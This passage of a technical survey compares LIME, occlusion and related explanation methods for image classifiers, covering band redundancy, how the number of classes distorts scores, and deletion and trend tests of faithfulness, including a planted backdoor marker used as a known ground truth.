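Channels usually record overlapping information, so hiding one may leave much of its information visible in the others. Whether this lowers the scores depends on how the model combines the channels. Suppose bands A and B are both 1 in real images of one class and both 0 in real images of every other class. The four models below then make the same predictions on every real image. The table gives their scores for an image of the first class, with a fill value of 0 and a wide kernel for LIME.

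| What the model does | Occlusion: A, B | LIME: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| uses only A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| averages A and B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| accepts either A or B | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| requires both A and B | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Occlusion misses both bands only in the third model. If 13 bands were interchangeable in this way, occlusion would give each one zero and LIME would give each one 1/4,096. In the first model, B gets zero although it contains the same information as A. That score correctly explains the model, but it doesn't mean that B is useless for the task.

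Bands in real datasets share much of their information. *Multicollinearity-Aware Parameter-Free Strategy for Hyperspectral Band Selection* (2025) tested four datasets and removed bands that were largely predictable from the others. This eliminated roughly 30% to 70% of the bands, depending on the cut-off.

Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Explainability*, measured the overlap among the ten bands of Sentinel-2 satellite images of French farmland. They used the participation ratio,

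$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the chosen bands. For five bands, PR is 5 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. Over all 252 ways of choosing five of the ten bands, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.62. Five bands therefore carried about as much independent variation as one to three uncorrelated ones.

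### Evidence from brain scans

The experiments on multi-channel images described here test whether explanations find the right channels in a fixed set. None of them measures how the quality of explanations changes when only the number of channels varies. Comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 doesn't isolate the effect of channel count either, because the pictures also differ.

Jin and colleagues trained a network to distinguish lower-grade from high-grade brain tumours in three-dimensional MRI scans with four sequences each. To find out how much the network relied on each sequence, they measured its accuracy with every combination of sequences visible and calculated Shapley values from the results. They then ranked the sequences by Shapley value and by the sum of the positive values in each sequence's heat map, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and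 −1 for opposite ones.

Occlusion averaged a τ of 0.60 and LIME 0.53. The best of the 16 methods, which multiplies the input by the gradient, averaged 0.87. Four sequences form six pairs, so without ties, a τ of 0.60 means about one pair in five was in the wrong order. The results varied widely, especially for LIME. KernelSHAP could not be scored because its implementation hid all four sequences together and produced the same map for each.

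The comparison may understate how faithful the maps were. The Shapley values are based on the network's accuracy over the whole test set, whereas each heat map explains one patient's scan, for which a different sequence may have mattered most. Jin and colleagues also used different replacement values, setting missing sequences to zero for the Shapley values but filling the window in their version of occlusion with random values that matched the sequence's mean and spread.

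A second experiment used synthetic tumours, so the correct answer was known in more detail. The tumour's shape always matched the label in the T1C sequence (a scan taken with a contrast agent) but only 70% of the time in another sequence, FLAIR. When the two conflicted, the trained network followed T1C 99% of the time. Each method's score was the share of its T1C heat map that fell inside the tumour. Occlusion scored 0.22 and LIME 0.05, while the best method, guided backpropagation, scored 0.49. The score ignored the FLAIR heat map, so it measured whether a method highlighted the right place in T1C but did not penalise it for also highlighting FLAIR.

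LIME did best on another test, in which Jin and colleagues removed the highest-ranked features first and measured how much faster accuracy fell than with random removal. LIME scored 0.37 and occlusion 0.13. As in Pihlgren and Främling's comparison, removing many parts at once probably favours LIME. Explaining the sequences separately also takes longer with each added sequence. An occlusion map took about 16 minutes on average and a LIME map about six, while several gradient methods took under three seconds.

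### Evidence from satellite images

LIME and occlusion can be useful even when images have many bands. Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos (2021), in *Evaluating explainable artificial intelligence methods for multi-label deep learning classification tasks*, compared ten explanation methods on two many-band satellite datasets, BigEarthNet and SEN12MS. They found occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM (which uses the network's internal activations) the most interpretable and reliable. However, none of the three gave detailed maps, and LIME and occlusion took a lot of computation.

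Satellite scenes also differ from ordinary photographs in the size of their objects. Klotz and colleagues note that a class such as farmland can cover much of the scene, so an occlusion window hides only a fraction of that area and the score hardly changes. LIME has a similar problem: the prediction stays the same until most regions are hidden, so the coefficients come out nearly equal. When object size causes poor results on satellite images, it is easy to blame the number of bands instead.

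Tahiliani and colleagues tested occlusion on a network that identified seven crops from a season of ten-band images. They set one band at a time to zero at every pixel and date. To check the resulting ranking, they removed the bands cumulatively, most important first, and measured the area under the curve of the correct crop's probability, where lower is better. The area was 0.079 for occlusion's order and 0.245 for a random order. So although the bands overlapped heavily, the network relied on some more than others, and occlusion could identify which.

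Part of this result comes from using zeros as the fill in both the ranking and the test. Occlusion's advantage over random order fell from 0.166 to 0.117 when the test replaced each removed band with its average value, and to 0.082 when it used the same band from another image.

The rankings were less consistent between networks. Two networks trained with the same code, data and random seed were almost equally accurate, but small non-deterministic differences in the GPU calculations led them to different solutions. Their occlusion rankings had a correlation of only 0.77. Because occlusion involves no sampling, the disagreement came from the networks themselves, as with the four models in the example above.

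Tahiliani and colleagues then trained new networks on only five bands, chosen from each network's Shapley ranking. These rankings agreed fairly well with the occlusion rankings. The scores below are mean intersection over union, which measures how much the predicted and actual crop areas overlap.

| Bands used for retraining | Ranking from first network | Ranking from second network |
|---|---|---|
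| top five | 0.889 | 0.905 |
| bottom five | 0.905 | 0.898 |

All ten bands gave 0.911 and an arbitrary set of five gave 0.902. The two top-five sets differed by only one band, yet following the ranking reduced performance in one case and improved it in the other. With all 18 crop classes, the top five did slightly better than the bottom five, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results are evidence against using explanations of one network to choose which bands to collect. The explanations may still have been faithful, because a new network can learn to use bands that the original one ignored.

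*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) found similar redundancy in a network that detects camouflaged objects in eight-band images. Retraining the network with one band removed always lowered performance somewhat, but it stayed high and was almost the same whichever band was missing. Performance was much worse when the network was trained on a single band.

Hyperspectral cameras record a hundred or more narrow bands. Haidar and Oramas (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Hyperspectral Imaging*, explained networks trained on images with 103 and 204 bands. They hid whole bands across each small image patch, which avoids multiplying the number of bands by the number of regions. One of their methods, RISE, used 5,000 random masks that each left half of the bands visible. With unlimited masks of this kind, RISE would rank the bands in the same order as LIME with a wide kernel. Another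 method approximated Shapley values by comparing predictions with and without each band in 30 random subsets. This takes 60 predictions per band, or 6,180 for 103 bands and 12,240 for 204.

When Haidar and Oramas replaced bands with their averages in order of importance, the network's confidence fell, then partly recovered as they replaced the last bands. They attribute the recovery to the averages being closer to the network's training data. A spectrum made entirely of averages may resemble that data more than one that mixes averages with real values, and hiding bands separately produces such mixtures.

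Networks retrained on as few as 30 of the selected bands were at least as accurate as those trained on the full spectrum. This is useful for building a more efficient classifier, but it is weak evidence that the explanations identified the right bands. If the bands are as redundant as those in the crop experiment, 30 bands chosen at random might do nearly as well.

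## How the number of classes matters

The number of classes K adds no forward passes to LIME or occlusion, because a single pass returns a score for every class. Running the classifier on LIME's n perturbed samples produces a table with n rows and K columns. Sokol and Flach (2020) note in *LIMEtree* that users normally fit surrogates only to the columns of the two or three most probable classes. Explaining all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 1,000 regressions but no further passes. Occlusion likewise produces one heat map per class from the same set of hidden windows.

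Apart from any change in the classifier itself, K therefore affects an explanation only through the target score. Most classifiers turn their logits z into probabilities with softmax,

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}},$$

so every class on the list contributes to the denominator. A classifier that can give one image several labels usually converts each logit to a probability separately. In that case, the other classes do not affect the target score and K has no direct effect.

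### How softmax rescales the same evidence

Suppose the target's logit is 5 above those of K − 1 rivals, which are all equal. If m is this margin, the target's probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-m}} .$$

Hiding one region lowers the margin from 5 to 4. The region provides the same evidence for any number of classes K, but its occlusion score varies widely with K.

| Classes (K) | Probability, region visible | Probability, region hidden | Drop | Drop as a share of the original |
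|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9933 | 0.9820 | 0.0113 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.9428 | 0.8585 | 0.0843 | 9% |
| 200 | 0.4272 | 0.2153 | 0.2119 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1293 | 0.0518 | 0.0775 | 60% |

The score is 19 times larger with 200 classes than with two, but falls again with 1,000. A softmax probability changes most when it is near one half, and in this example the score would peak at 0.245 with 91 classes. With two classes, the target is so far ahead that losing one unit of margin barely changes its probability. With 1,000, the other classes together already hold most of the probability. A user who ignored scores below 0.1 would keep this region with 200 classes and discard it in the other three cases.

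Raw scores from datasets with different numbers of classes are therefore not comparable. Dividing each drop by the original probability doesn't solve the problem, as the last column shows.

### Logits, probabilities and log-odds

One alternative is to explain the log-odds, which can be written as

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}=z_c-\log\sum_{k\ne c}e^{z_k}.$$

With equal rivals, the log-odds are m − log(K − 1), so hiding the region lowers them by exactly 1 for every K. For occlusion, choosing between probability and log-odds changes the size of the scores but not the order of the regions, because the probability always rises with the log-odds. The choice can change LIME's order, because LIME averages the scores over many samples.

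The target's own logit is simpler still, but it doesn't account for the other classes. If hiding a region lowers all K logits by 1, the probabilities stay the same while the target's logit falls by 1. A rival class can also change the target's probability without affecting its logit. For one photograph, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". Suppose that hiding the sauce eliminated the second class and left every other logit unchanged. The probability of "ice cream" would rise to 0.47/0.56 = 0.84. Occlusion would then give the sauce a score of −0.37 for "ice cream" if it explained the probability, and 0 if it explained the logit. Both scores are correct, because the sauce lowers the probability of "ice cream" without changing the network's evidence for it.

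Another option is the margin over the highest-scoring other class. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this margin alongside the logit and the probability, and treats a fall in it as a loss of separation between the two classes.

Log-odds can exaggerate small changes in a confident prediction. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 lowers the log-odds by 2.3, although the classifier is still almost certain. If a program rounds the probability to exactly 1, the log-odds become infinite. Probabilities may be better for finding out what could change the decision, whereas log-odds suit comparisons between datasets with different numbers of classes.

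For LIME, the choice between explaining log-odds and probabilities also affects the sampling error. If each region adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, explaining the log-odds involves no sampling error, but explaining the probabilities does, because they are a nonlinear function of the log-odds. Few real networks are likely to be this simple.

### Half-hidden images and their rivals

LIME typically hides about half of the regions in each sample, so the samples usually have much smaller margins than the intact image. For example, the intact image might have a margin of 10 while the samples have margins between 1 and 3.

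| Classes (K) | Probability for the intact image | Probabilities for the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.731 to 0.953 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.232 to 0.691 |
| 200 | 0.991 | 0.013 to 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.003 to 0.020 |

With 1,000 classes, the classifier gives the intact image a score of 0.96, but no perturbed sample scores above 0.02. Low range coverage, the warning sign discussed earlier, can therefore result from having many classes as well as many regions.

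Flat scores do not necessarily distort the ranking of regions. When the target's probability is small, it is approximately $e^m/(K-1)$. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 classes would then halve every score, coefficient and standard error without changing the ranking. The heat map would look fainter only if the display used a fixed colour scale.

The exponential curve is more damaging than the small scores. Suppose many regions each add a little to the margin, so that the samples' margins are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation τ. A linear surrogate then explains a share of the variance in the scores equal to

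$$\frac{\tau^2}{e^{\tau^2}-1}.$$

This is 58% for τ = 1 but 7% for τ = 2, when a few samples with unusually large margins dominate the regression. The same happens in reverse with two classes and a large margin, because the probability approaches 1 along the same kind of curve. The surrogate fits best when the samples' probabilities are in the middle of the range, so LIME's precision has no simple trend with K.

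The hidden patches may themselves count as evidence for some competing classes more than others. For example, an image made of visible and blank patches looks somewhat like a jigsaw puzzle or a maze, which are both ImageNet classes. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, warn that greying out regions often produces unrealistic images unlike any the classifier saw in training. In one of their photographs, the probability of "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, but to 0.003 when LIME greyed out parts of the background and left the car visible.

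Evidence for another class can lower the target's probability even if the evidence for the target is intact. If the target has a logit of 10 and the 999 other classes have logits of 0, the target's probability is 0.96. If the blank patches then raise the logit for "maze" to 10, the target's probability drops to 0.49, although its logit is still 10. Explaining the target's logit instead of its probability would avoid this problem, but the patches could still change the logit itself. The effect also depends on which classes the model has. A classifier with ten animal classes cannot predict "maze", but a list of 1,000 classes is more likely to include something that resembles a damaged image.

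How finely the class list divides similar objects also matters. Sokol and Flach explained a photograph that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they hid all but one of its 11 regions by filling each with its mean colour, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" 77%. When they used black instead, the two most probable labels were "Siberian husky" at 59% and "chihuahua" at 17%. A single dog class that combined the probabilities of all the breeds would still have scored at least 76% with the black fill, so the change of fill would have mattered much less.

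### Filling the gaps with generated content

Agarwal and Nguyen filled the hidden regions with an inpainter, a generative network trained to complete pictures with missing parts, to make the altered images look more natural. They call this version of LIME "LIME-G". Ideally, hiding a bird on a branch then produces an ordinary photograph of the branch, with no blank patches that could look like a maze.

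One test replaced the whole bird in 1,000 photographs. The classifier recognised 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after filling with random noise. Noise reduced recognition more than inpainting did, so removing evidence is not an advantage specific to inpainting, and the case for it depends on realism. In tests on ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes, explanations with inpainting were about as accurate as the original explanations or more accurate, and less sensitive to settings.

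In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) measured the realism of that first inpainter's images using the Fréchet inception distance. This compares a network's internal responses to real and altered images, and lower values mean a closer match. Ordinary LIME samples, filled with mean colours, scored 30.5 and LIME-G samples scored 56.5, so by this measure the inpainter had made LIME's samples less realistic. Their own version, LILI, uses a newer inpainter and scored 6.7.

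A low distance is not enough, however, because an inpainter that put the hidden object back would score close to zero. The newer inpainter sometimes does this. In one image, it rebuilt three hidden rose hips from traces around the edges of the hidden area, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. Enlarging the hidden area by 8 pixels on every side covered the traces, and the confidence dropped sharply. An inpainter can also add object features that were not there before. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept a bird and used their inpainter to replace the background, it added feathers and beaks. LIME often hides background while leaving parts of the object visible, so its inpainted samples may contain extra evidence for the target.

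In a test on 100 ImageNet images, Lindl and colleagues report better explanations from LILI than from LIME or LIME-G. In their example of a sticking plaster, LILI ranked the plaster first, while eight simple fills all failed to. However, in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) changed one ingredient at a time in generative versions of Integrated Gradients, a different explanation method, and found that plain random noise did as well or better. This is a reason for caution and makes random noise a useful control, but the finding may not hold for LIME, because Integrated Gradients works from gradients instead of hidden regions.

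Inpainting also takes time. Agarwal and Nguyen report that inpainting a 512 × 512 image takes 0.2 seconds on a GPU, which would add over three minutes to a LIME explanation with 1,000 samples of that size.

### When there are only a few classes

When there are few classes, a network has fewer options for classifying an image whose content is hidden. A network that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" must assign even a blank scan to one of them. Suppose it gives the blank scan a probability of 0.98 for "no tumour". Hiding parts of a healthy scan then hardly changes the score for "no tumour", and LIME and occlusion both return a nearly empty map. The map is accurate, since the absence of a tumour has no particular location, but a user could easily mistake it for a failure. In a scan with a tumour, hiding the tumour would change the prediction, so both methods could find it.

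Even when a fill leaves the classifier completely undecided, the drop in score depends on the number of classes, K. An undecided classifier gives each class a score of 1/K, so a score that starts at 0.99 can fall by 0.49 with two classes and by 0.989 with 1,000. A faithfulness test that adds up these drops will produce smaller numbers for the two-class problem, regardless of how good the explanations are.

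Flood mapping has the same difficulty. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) tests explanations of a network that divides radar images into water and background, with no third class to represent the absence of water. The test first removes patches that support the class being explained, then neutral patches, and finally those that count against the class.

In *Few-class Fidelity*, Marchadour, Soto Vega and colleagues (2026) designed a faithfulness metric for applications with few classes, which alters images so that they still resemble the training data but make the classifier uncertain. This avoids unnatural fills and blank images that happen to belong to one of the classes. They applied the metric to ImageNet vehicles and a medical CT dataset, and compared the results with measures of how well explanations match object outlines. They conclude that the domain, data preparation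 and choice of explanation method are closely connected. A ranking of methods from a 1,000-class benchmark may therefore not hold for a two-class medical task.

An earlier study, *Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Deep Learning Classifiers for Computed Tomography* (Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues, 2022), found a critical discrepancy between faithfulness scores and agreement with outlines drawn by experts. The outlines reflect what a doctor expects to matter, which may differ from what the network used, so they cannot replace a faithfulness metric even when the number of classes, K, is small.

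### Explaining several classes together

LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, which makes it hard to see how classes compete. Sokol and Flach object that users have to relate the explanations themselves and may draw conclusions the method doesn't support. For example, the same region can matter for two classes to different degrees.

LIME's surrogates for different classes are linked if they use the same samples, the same weights and all the regions. The K class probabilities of each sample add up to 1, and the regression is linear in the scores, so the K coefficients of each region add up to zero. With two classes, one explanation is the other with its signs reversed. Subtracting one class's coefficients from another's gives the same coefficients as using LIME to explain the difference between their probabilities. A user can therefore examine why the network preferred an electric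 guitar to an acoustic one without running the network again.

This consistency disappears if LIME uses a new random seed for each class or keeps a different subset of regions in each class's surrogate. With separate seeds, sampling error could make an irrelevant region appear to support both classes of a two-class problem, although no region can support both.

Sokol and Flach warn that when a model is overconfident, the surrogate for any class except the top one may be very sensitive to the choice of samples. If the top class has nearly all the probability in most samples, another class's probability is close to zero in all but a few, and those few determine the coefficients of its surrogate. The strict detector's explanations were unreliable for the same reason.

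LIMEtree replaces the separate surrogates with a single regression tree. Each split depends on whether one region is visible, and each leaf gives an estimated probability for every class being explained. Because the classes share the same splits, a user can hide a region and see which class's probability rises as another's falls.

A tree can also represent interactions that a linear surrogate misses. In the "Eskimo dog" photograph, LIME gave the two most important regions coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. Showing only the first gave the label a probability of 77%, and adding the second raised it only to 81%. A tree can give the second region a small effect when the first is visible and a larger one when it is hidden. A tree that branches on region A first also needs only four leaves to represent the earlier classifier, which relies on B when A is visible and on C when A is hidden. An algorithm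 that chooses each branch for its immediate gain in accuracy would not branch on A first, because A alone does not change the average score.

Sokol and Flach show that the tree matches the classifier perfectly under certain conditions, and they compare it with LIME on image classifiers using measurements and worked examples. However, with 11 regions there are 2,048 combinations, and a tree with a separate leaf for each would reproduce every score but be too large to read. It would also reproduce any effect of the blank patches on the scores, because a better surrogate doesn't make the altered images more natural.

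### Accuracy and confidence

More classes also usually make the task harder. Cao, Jain and colleagues (2025) built *Few-Class Arena*, a benchmark for image classifiers with few classes, because the standard benchmarks have between 80 and 1,000 classes. They report that the best models trained on a subset of the classes were more accurate than the best trained on all of them. In He and colleagues' comparison, ResNet18 was far less accurate with the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet than with the ten of CIFAR-10.

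Lower accuracy does not necessarily make an explanation less faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, points out that faithfulness depends on how well an explanation reflects the model, not on how well the model performs. But lower confidence affects the measurements, because a predicted probability of 0.4 can fall by at most 0.4. A less accurate model may also rely on odd cues, and an explanation that correctly highlights them will look wrong to anyone expecting it to highlight the object.

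The mix of classes can matter as well as their number. Baer, Grau and colleagues investigated reports that tests based on hiding parts of the input perform differently depending on the predicted class, even within the same dataset. They used artificial time series in which the important features were known. If the same is true of image tests, replacing ten classes with 200 others could change the average result even if the explanation method stayed the same.

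An experiment could isolate the direct effect of K by taking a 1,000-class network, keeping only the logits of ten classes and recalculating the softmax. The images and the remaining logits would be the same, so explanations of the logits could not change, and any difference in the explanations of probabilities would come from removing the other 990 classes. Training a new network on the ten classes would add the indirect effect. A network that only separates dogs from trucks does not need the details of fur and ears that distinguish breeds, so a faithful explanation of the same photograph might highlight different regions.

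## Testing faithfulness on larger images: deletion tests and trend tests

A low faithfulness score on a large image can mean that the explanation is poor or that the test does not work on such images. Scoring random pixels as a control helps to tell these apart, because they should score worse than any real explanation. He et al. included this control, and in one of their tests random pixels scored better than both LIME and occlusion on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They then designed new tests and used them to find that LIME loses faithfulness on complex data while occlusion keeps it.

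Comparing heat maps with object outlines would avoid the problem, but it tests the classifier as much as the explanation. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed this with a linear classifier of MNIST digits, whose weights give a correct explanation of its output. They changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it added the same large amount to every class's score. Accuracy stayed at 79.51% and the explanations were still correct, but the share of explanations whose highest point fell on the digit dropped from 100% to 0%.

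### Deleting and transplanting the top pixels

He and colleagues took the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and used them in three existing tests:

- **Reduction.** Black out these pixels in the original image and measure how far the target probability falls.
- **Synthesis.** Copy them onto an all-black image and measure how far the target probability rises.
- **Augmentation.** Add them to a random test image of another class and measure how far the target probability rises.

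A higher score is better in all three. The table gives the scores in percentage points.

| Dataset | Test | Occlusion | LIME | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | reduction | 75.71 | 62.26 | 1.02 |
| MNIST | synthesis | 71.29 | 60.88 | 1.50 |
| MNIST | augmentation | 19.00 | 12.96 | 16.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | reduction | 40.63 | 27.15 | 64.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | synthesis | 4.82 | 13.10 | 0.22 |
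| CIFAR-10 | augmentation | 1.15 | 1.70 | 1.62 |
| Tiny ImageNet | reduction | 63.55 | 43.01 | 67.35 |
| Tiny ImageNet | synthesis | 2.49 | 10.83 | 0.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | augmentation | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

On MNIST, reduction and synthesis separate the explanations from random pixels by a wide margin. But even there, LIME and five of the other nine methods scored below random on augmentation.

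In the reduction test on CIFAR-10, random pixels beat all ten methods. On Tiny ImageNet, they beat all but Saliency (68.46), which maps how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. He et al. call this failure random dominance. It also appeared when they deleted smaller shares of the pixels, down to 2%.

### Why random deletion does so much damage

Most of an MNIST image is already black, so blacking out a random tenth of it removes only about a tenth of the digit and changes little else. Doing the same to a photograph covers it in black specks. This difference probably explains most of the jump in the random score from 1 to 65 points. Image size and class count cannot explain it, because both datasets have 32 × 32 inputs and ten classes. Repeating the MNIST test with a grey fill would show how much the black background matters.

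The number of channels may affect the result through the random control. He and colleagues define an explanation as one score per input value, so each pixel of a colour image has three scores. If their control draws individual values at random, a tenth of the values will include at least one from about 27% of the pixels (1 − 0.9³). LIME and occlusion normally give all of a pixel's channels the same score, so their top tenth comes from only 10% of the pixels.

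The test may also have a ceiling on Tiny ImageNet, because the network is less accurate there and its average starting probability is probably not far above 67%. If random specks already ruin most predictions, no explanation can do much better.

He and colleagues suspect that the altered images are too unlike the training data. They ran a detector for out-of-distribution images on CIFAR-10, and it flagged 10.15% of the original test images, 58.66% of those from the augmentation test, 64.24% from reduction and 99.99% from synthesis. The tests do rely on unusual images, but these may not be enough to cause random dominance. In the synthesis test, where the detector flagged nearly every image, random pixels scored below all ten methods.

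The results differ because a low target probability counts as success in the reduction test and as failure in the synthesis test. An unnatural image tends to lower that probability whatever its pixels show, so the same damage raises reduction scores and lowers synthesis scores. The detector's results cover only CIFAR-10, so they cannot show whether the problem grows with image size.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, compared 14 methods with random maps on eight datasets, at 28 × 28, 32 × 32 and 224 × 224 pixels. On the two 28 × 28 greyscale datasets, most methods beat the random map on nearly every measure, while the results on colour images were mixed. Most tests also ranked the methods most consistently from image to image on the greyscale datasets, but there was no clear difference between 32 × 32 and 224 × 224 colour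 images. As in the comparison by He and colleagues, the tests worked less well on colour images than on simple greyscale ones, but did not get steadily worse as the number of pixels increased.

### Scattered pixels and compact regions

On both photographic datasets, LIME does worse than occlusion in the reduction test but better in the synthesis test, where it scores 13.10 against 4.82 on CIFAR-10 and 10.83 against 2.49 on Tiny ImageNet. Across all ten methods, the reduction and synthesis rankings are nearly reversed on these datasets, with a rank correlation of about −0.9. On MNIST, the two rankings agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. LIME and KernelSHAP, the two methods that score whole regions, rank last in reduction and first in synthesis on both photographic datasets.

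One interpretation is that the test results depend on the shape of the selected area as well as its content. A convolutional network processes an image through small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, so scattered deletions disturb more of the filters' inputs than a compact block of the same area does. In a 224 × 224 image, blackening a tenth of the pixels at random removes at least one pixel from 61% of all 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, while blackening a single square of the same area affects only about 11%.

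Keeping pixels has the opposite effect. Keeping a random tenth of the pixels leaves about one 3 × 3 neighbourhood in a billion intact, whereas keeping a square of the same area preserves nearly 10% of them. LIME's top pixels come in whole regions, so deleting them would do little damage and keeping them would preserve recognisable texture.

Wang and Wang provide the best evidence for this interpretation. They masked pixels in 224 × 224 ImageNet photographs, either in the order given by one of six explanation methods or at random. At first, random masking lowered the target score faster than masking by explanation. The three methods that selected isolated pixels outperformed the three, including Grad-CAM, that selected adjoining ones.

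To separate the effects of shape and content, Wang and Wang then masked, in random order, the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This lowered the score faster than masking pixels in Grad-CAM's own order or masking random pixels from the whole image. Both the location of the pixels and their isolation therefore matter. They acknowledge that the separation is only approximate, because they could not change how isolated the masked pixels were without also changing which part of the picture those pixels covered.

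In a related result, Gevaert and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some measures and a group of finer-grained gradient methods did well on others. They suggest that the coarseness of the maps could be the cause. Neither study compared LIME with occlusion on this point, so compactness is only a possible explanation for the results in the table above.

The two tests would sometimes disagree even if shape had no effect. Sarpong and Commey distinguish comprehensiveness, the drop after removing the top features, from sufficiency, the drop after keeping only those features. In the earlier either-or classifier, each region is sufficient alone, so deleting just one changes nothing. LIME's samples hide about half the image, so its rankings may be better suited to finding sufficient regions.

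A fairer control for LIME would delete random regions instead of random pixels. If LIME beat random regions but lost to random pixels, the shape of the deleted area would explain its poor result. The same doubt applies to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which tested explanations of networks that classify defects on silicon wafers. On a ResNet, deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order left an average probability of 0.486, compared with 0.498 for a random order (lower is better). The paper concludes that the highlighted pixels carry almost no signal beyond chance. But Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so comparing them with scattered pixels may underrate them.

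### Fill values and attempts at repair

Researchers usually delete pixels step by step and measure the area under the probability curve. Insertion does the reverse, starting from a blank image and restoring the most important pixels first. The reduction and synthesis tests correspond to single points on these two curves. The method is still standard. For example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores explanations by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, but notes that the result can be sensitive to the settings.

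Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the fill value can determine which explanation scores best on a deletion test, even when the classifier is linear. Suppose pixel i has the value $x_i$ and the weight $w_i$. If the test replaces the pixel with zero, the score falls by $w_ix_i$, so occlusion with a zero fill gives the best possible order of deletion. If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel, the expected change is $w_i/2$. The best order then depends only on the weights, which are what Saliency shows. Both explanations are correct, because they describe different changes to the image.

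Picard and colleagues tried 11 fills on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and found that the deletion test's ranking of explanation methods depended heavily on the fill. The insertion test's ranking was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution images. The fills that removed the most information also produced the most unnatural images. Their own fill, which they optimise so that the network's second-to-last layer outputs zeros, improved this trade-off. They tested it only on ImageNet, so its behaviour on smaller images is unknown.

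Gevaert and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 between deletion scores with different fills on ImageNet, which seems to contradict this. But they calculated the correlations across images for one method at a time. Images with predictions that change easily will score similarly under any fill, so the correlations could be high even if the order of the methods changes. Gevaert and colleagues also deleted at most 15% of the pixels.

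Changing the test can change a method's rank as much as changing the fill. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranked methods on 11 faithfulness measures. Depending on the measure, occlusion ranked between 2nd and 16th and LIME between 9th and 17th.

Several tests are designed to avoid the problem of unnatural images. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two. ROAR retrains the network on images without the supposedly important pixels, so that it gets used to the gaps. ROAD fills the gaps with estimated content, because the shape of a gap can reveal the class. Gevaert et al. object that ROAR no longer tests the original model, since the retrained network may learn to use other parts of the image, and He et al. raise a similar objection.

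*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) deletes single parts of the image and aligns the training images with the test images, so that one network can evaluate every method. It also warns that step-by-step deletion scores depend on the network's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration therefore affects any comparison of these scores between datasets, because each dataset needs its own network.

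Image size also affects the tests directly:

- Some tests delete patches, and the patches have to grow with the image. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) used 14-pixel patches on ImageNet and 2-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, a sixteenth of the image's width in both cases.
- Other tests remove random sets of values and correlate the drop in the score with the importance of the removed values. Kavak and Wachinger use 100 such sets on inputs with 150,528 values. Gevaert and colleagues found that removing whole regions instead made this kind of test much less noisy, especially on 224 × 224 images.

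A random control provides a lower reference point for the score but no upper one. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends adding a brute-force search for the most damaging deletion order. Without this search, we cannot tell whether LIME's 43 points on Tiny ImageNet are far below the best possible score or only below what scattered pixels can achieve.

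### Three trend tests

The trend tests by He and colleagues make a series of known changes to the network or the image and check whether the explanations change accordingly, rather than deleting the pixels that an explanation ranks highest. Two of the tests use the white square from the experiment on LIME's settings as a marker. He and colleagues added it to the lower right corner of 5% of the training images and labelled all of those images as one chosen class. The network learns a hidden rule linking the square to that class, which security researchers call a backdoor.

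1. **A marker learned gradually** (the evolving-model-with-backdoor test). Start with a trained network that has never seen the marker, continue training with marked images, and save copies of the network along the way. For each copy, record the probability of the marker's class on a marked image, and the share of the marker's pixels that appear in the explanation's top 10%. The two should rise together.
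2. **A marker shown in part** (the partial-trigger test). Take the finished network and show it the same image with 10% of the marker, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. Record the same two numbers at each step.
3. **Ordinary training** (the evolving-model test). Train a network without a marker and save copies. Between each copy and the next, record how much the loss (the network's training error) changed and what share of the explanation's top 10% changed. Both changes should shrink as training settles down.

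Each test yields two series of numbers, a and b. The score is their Pearson correlation,

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}},$$

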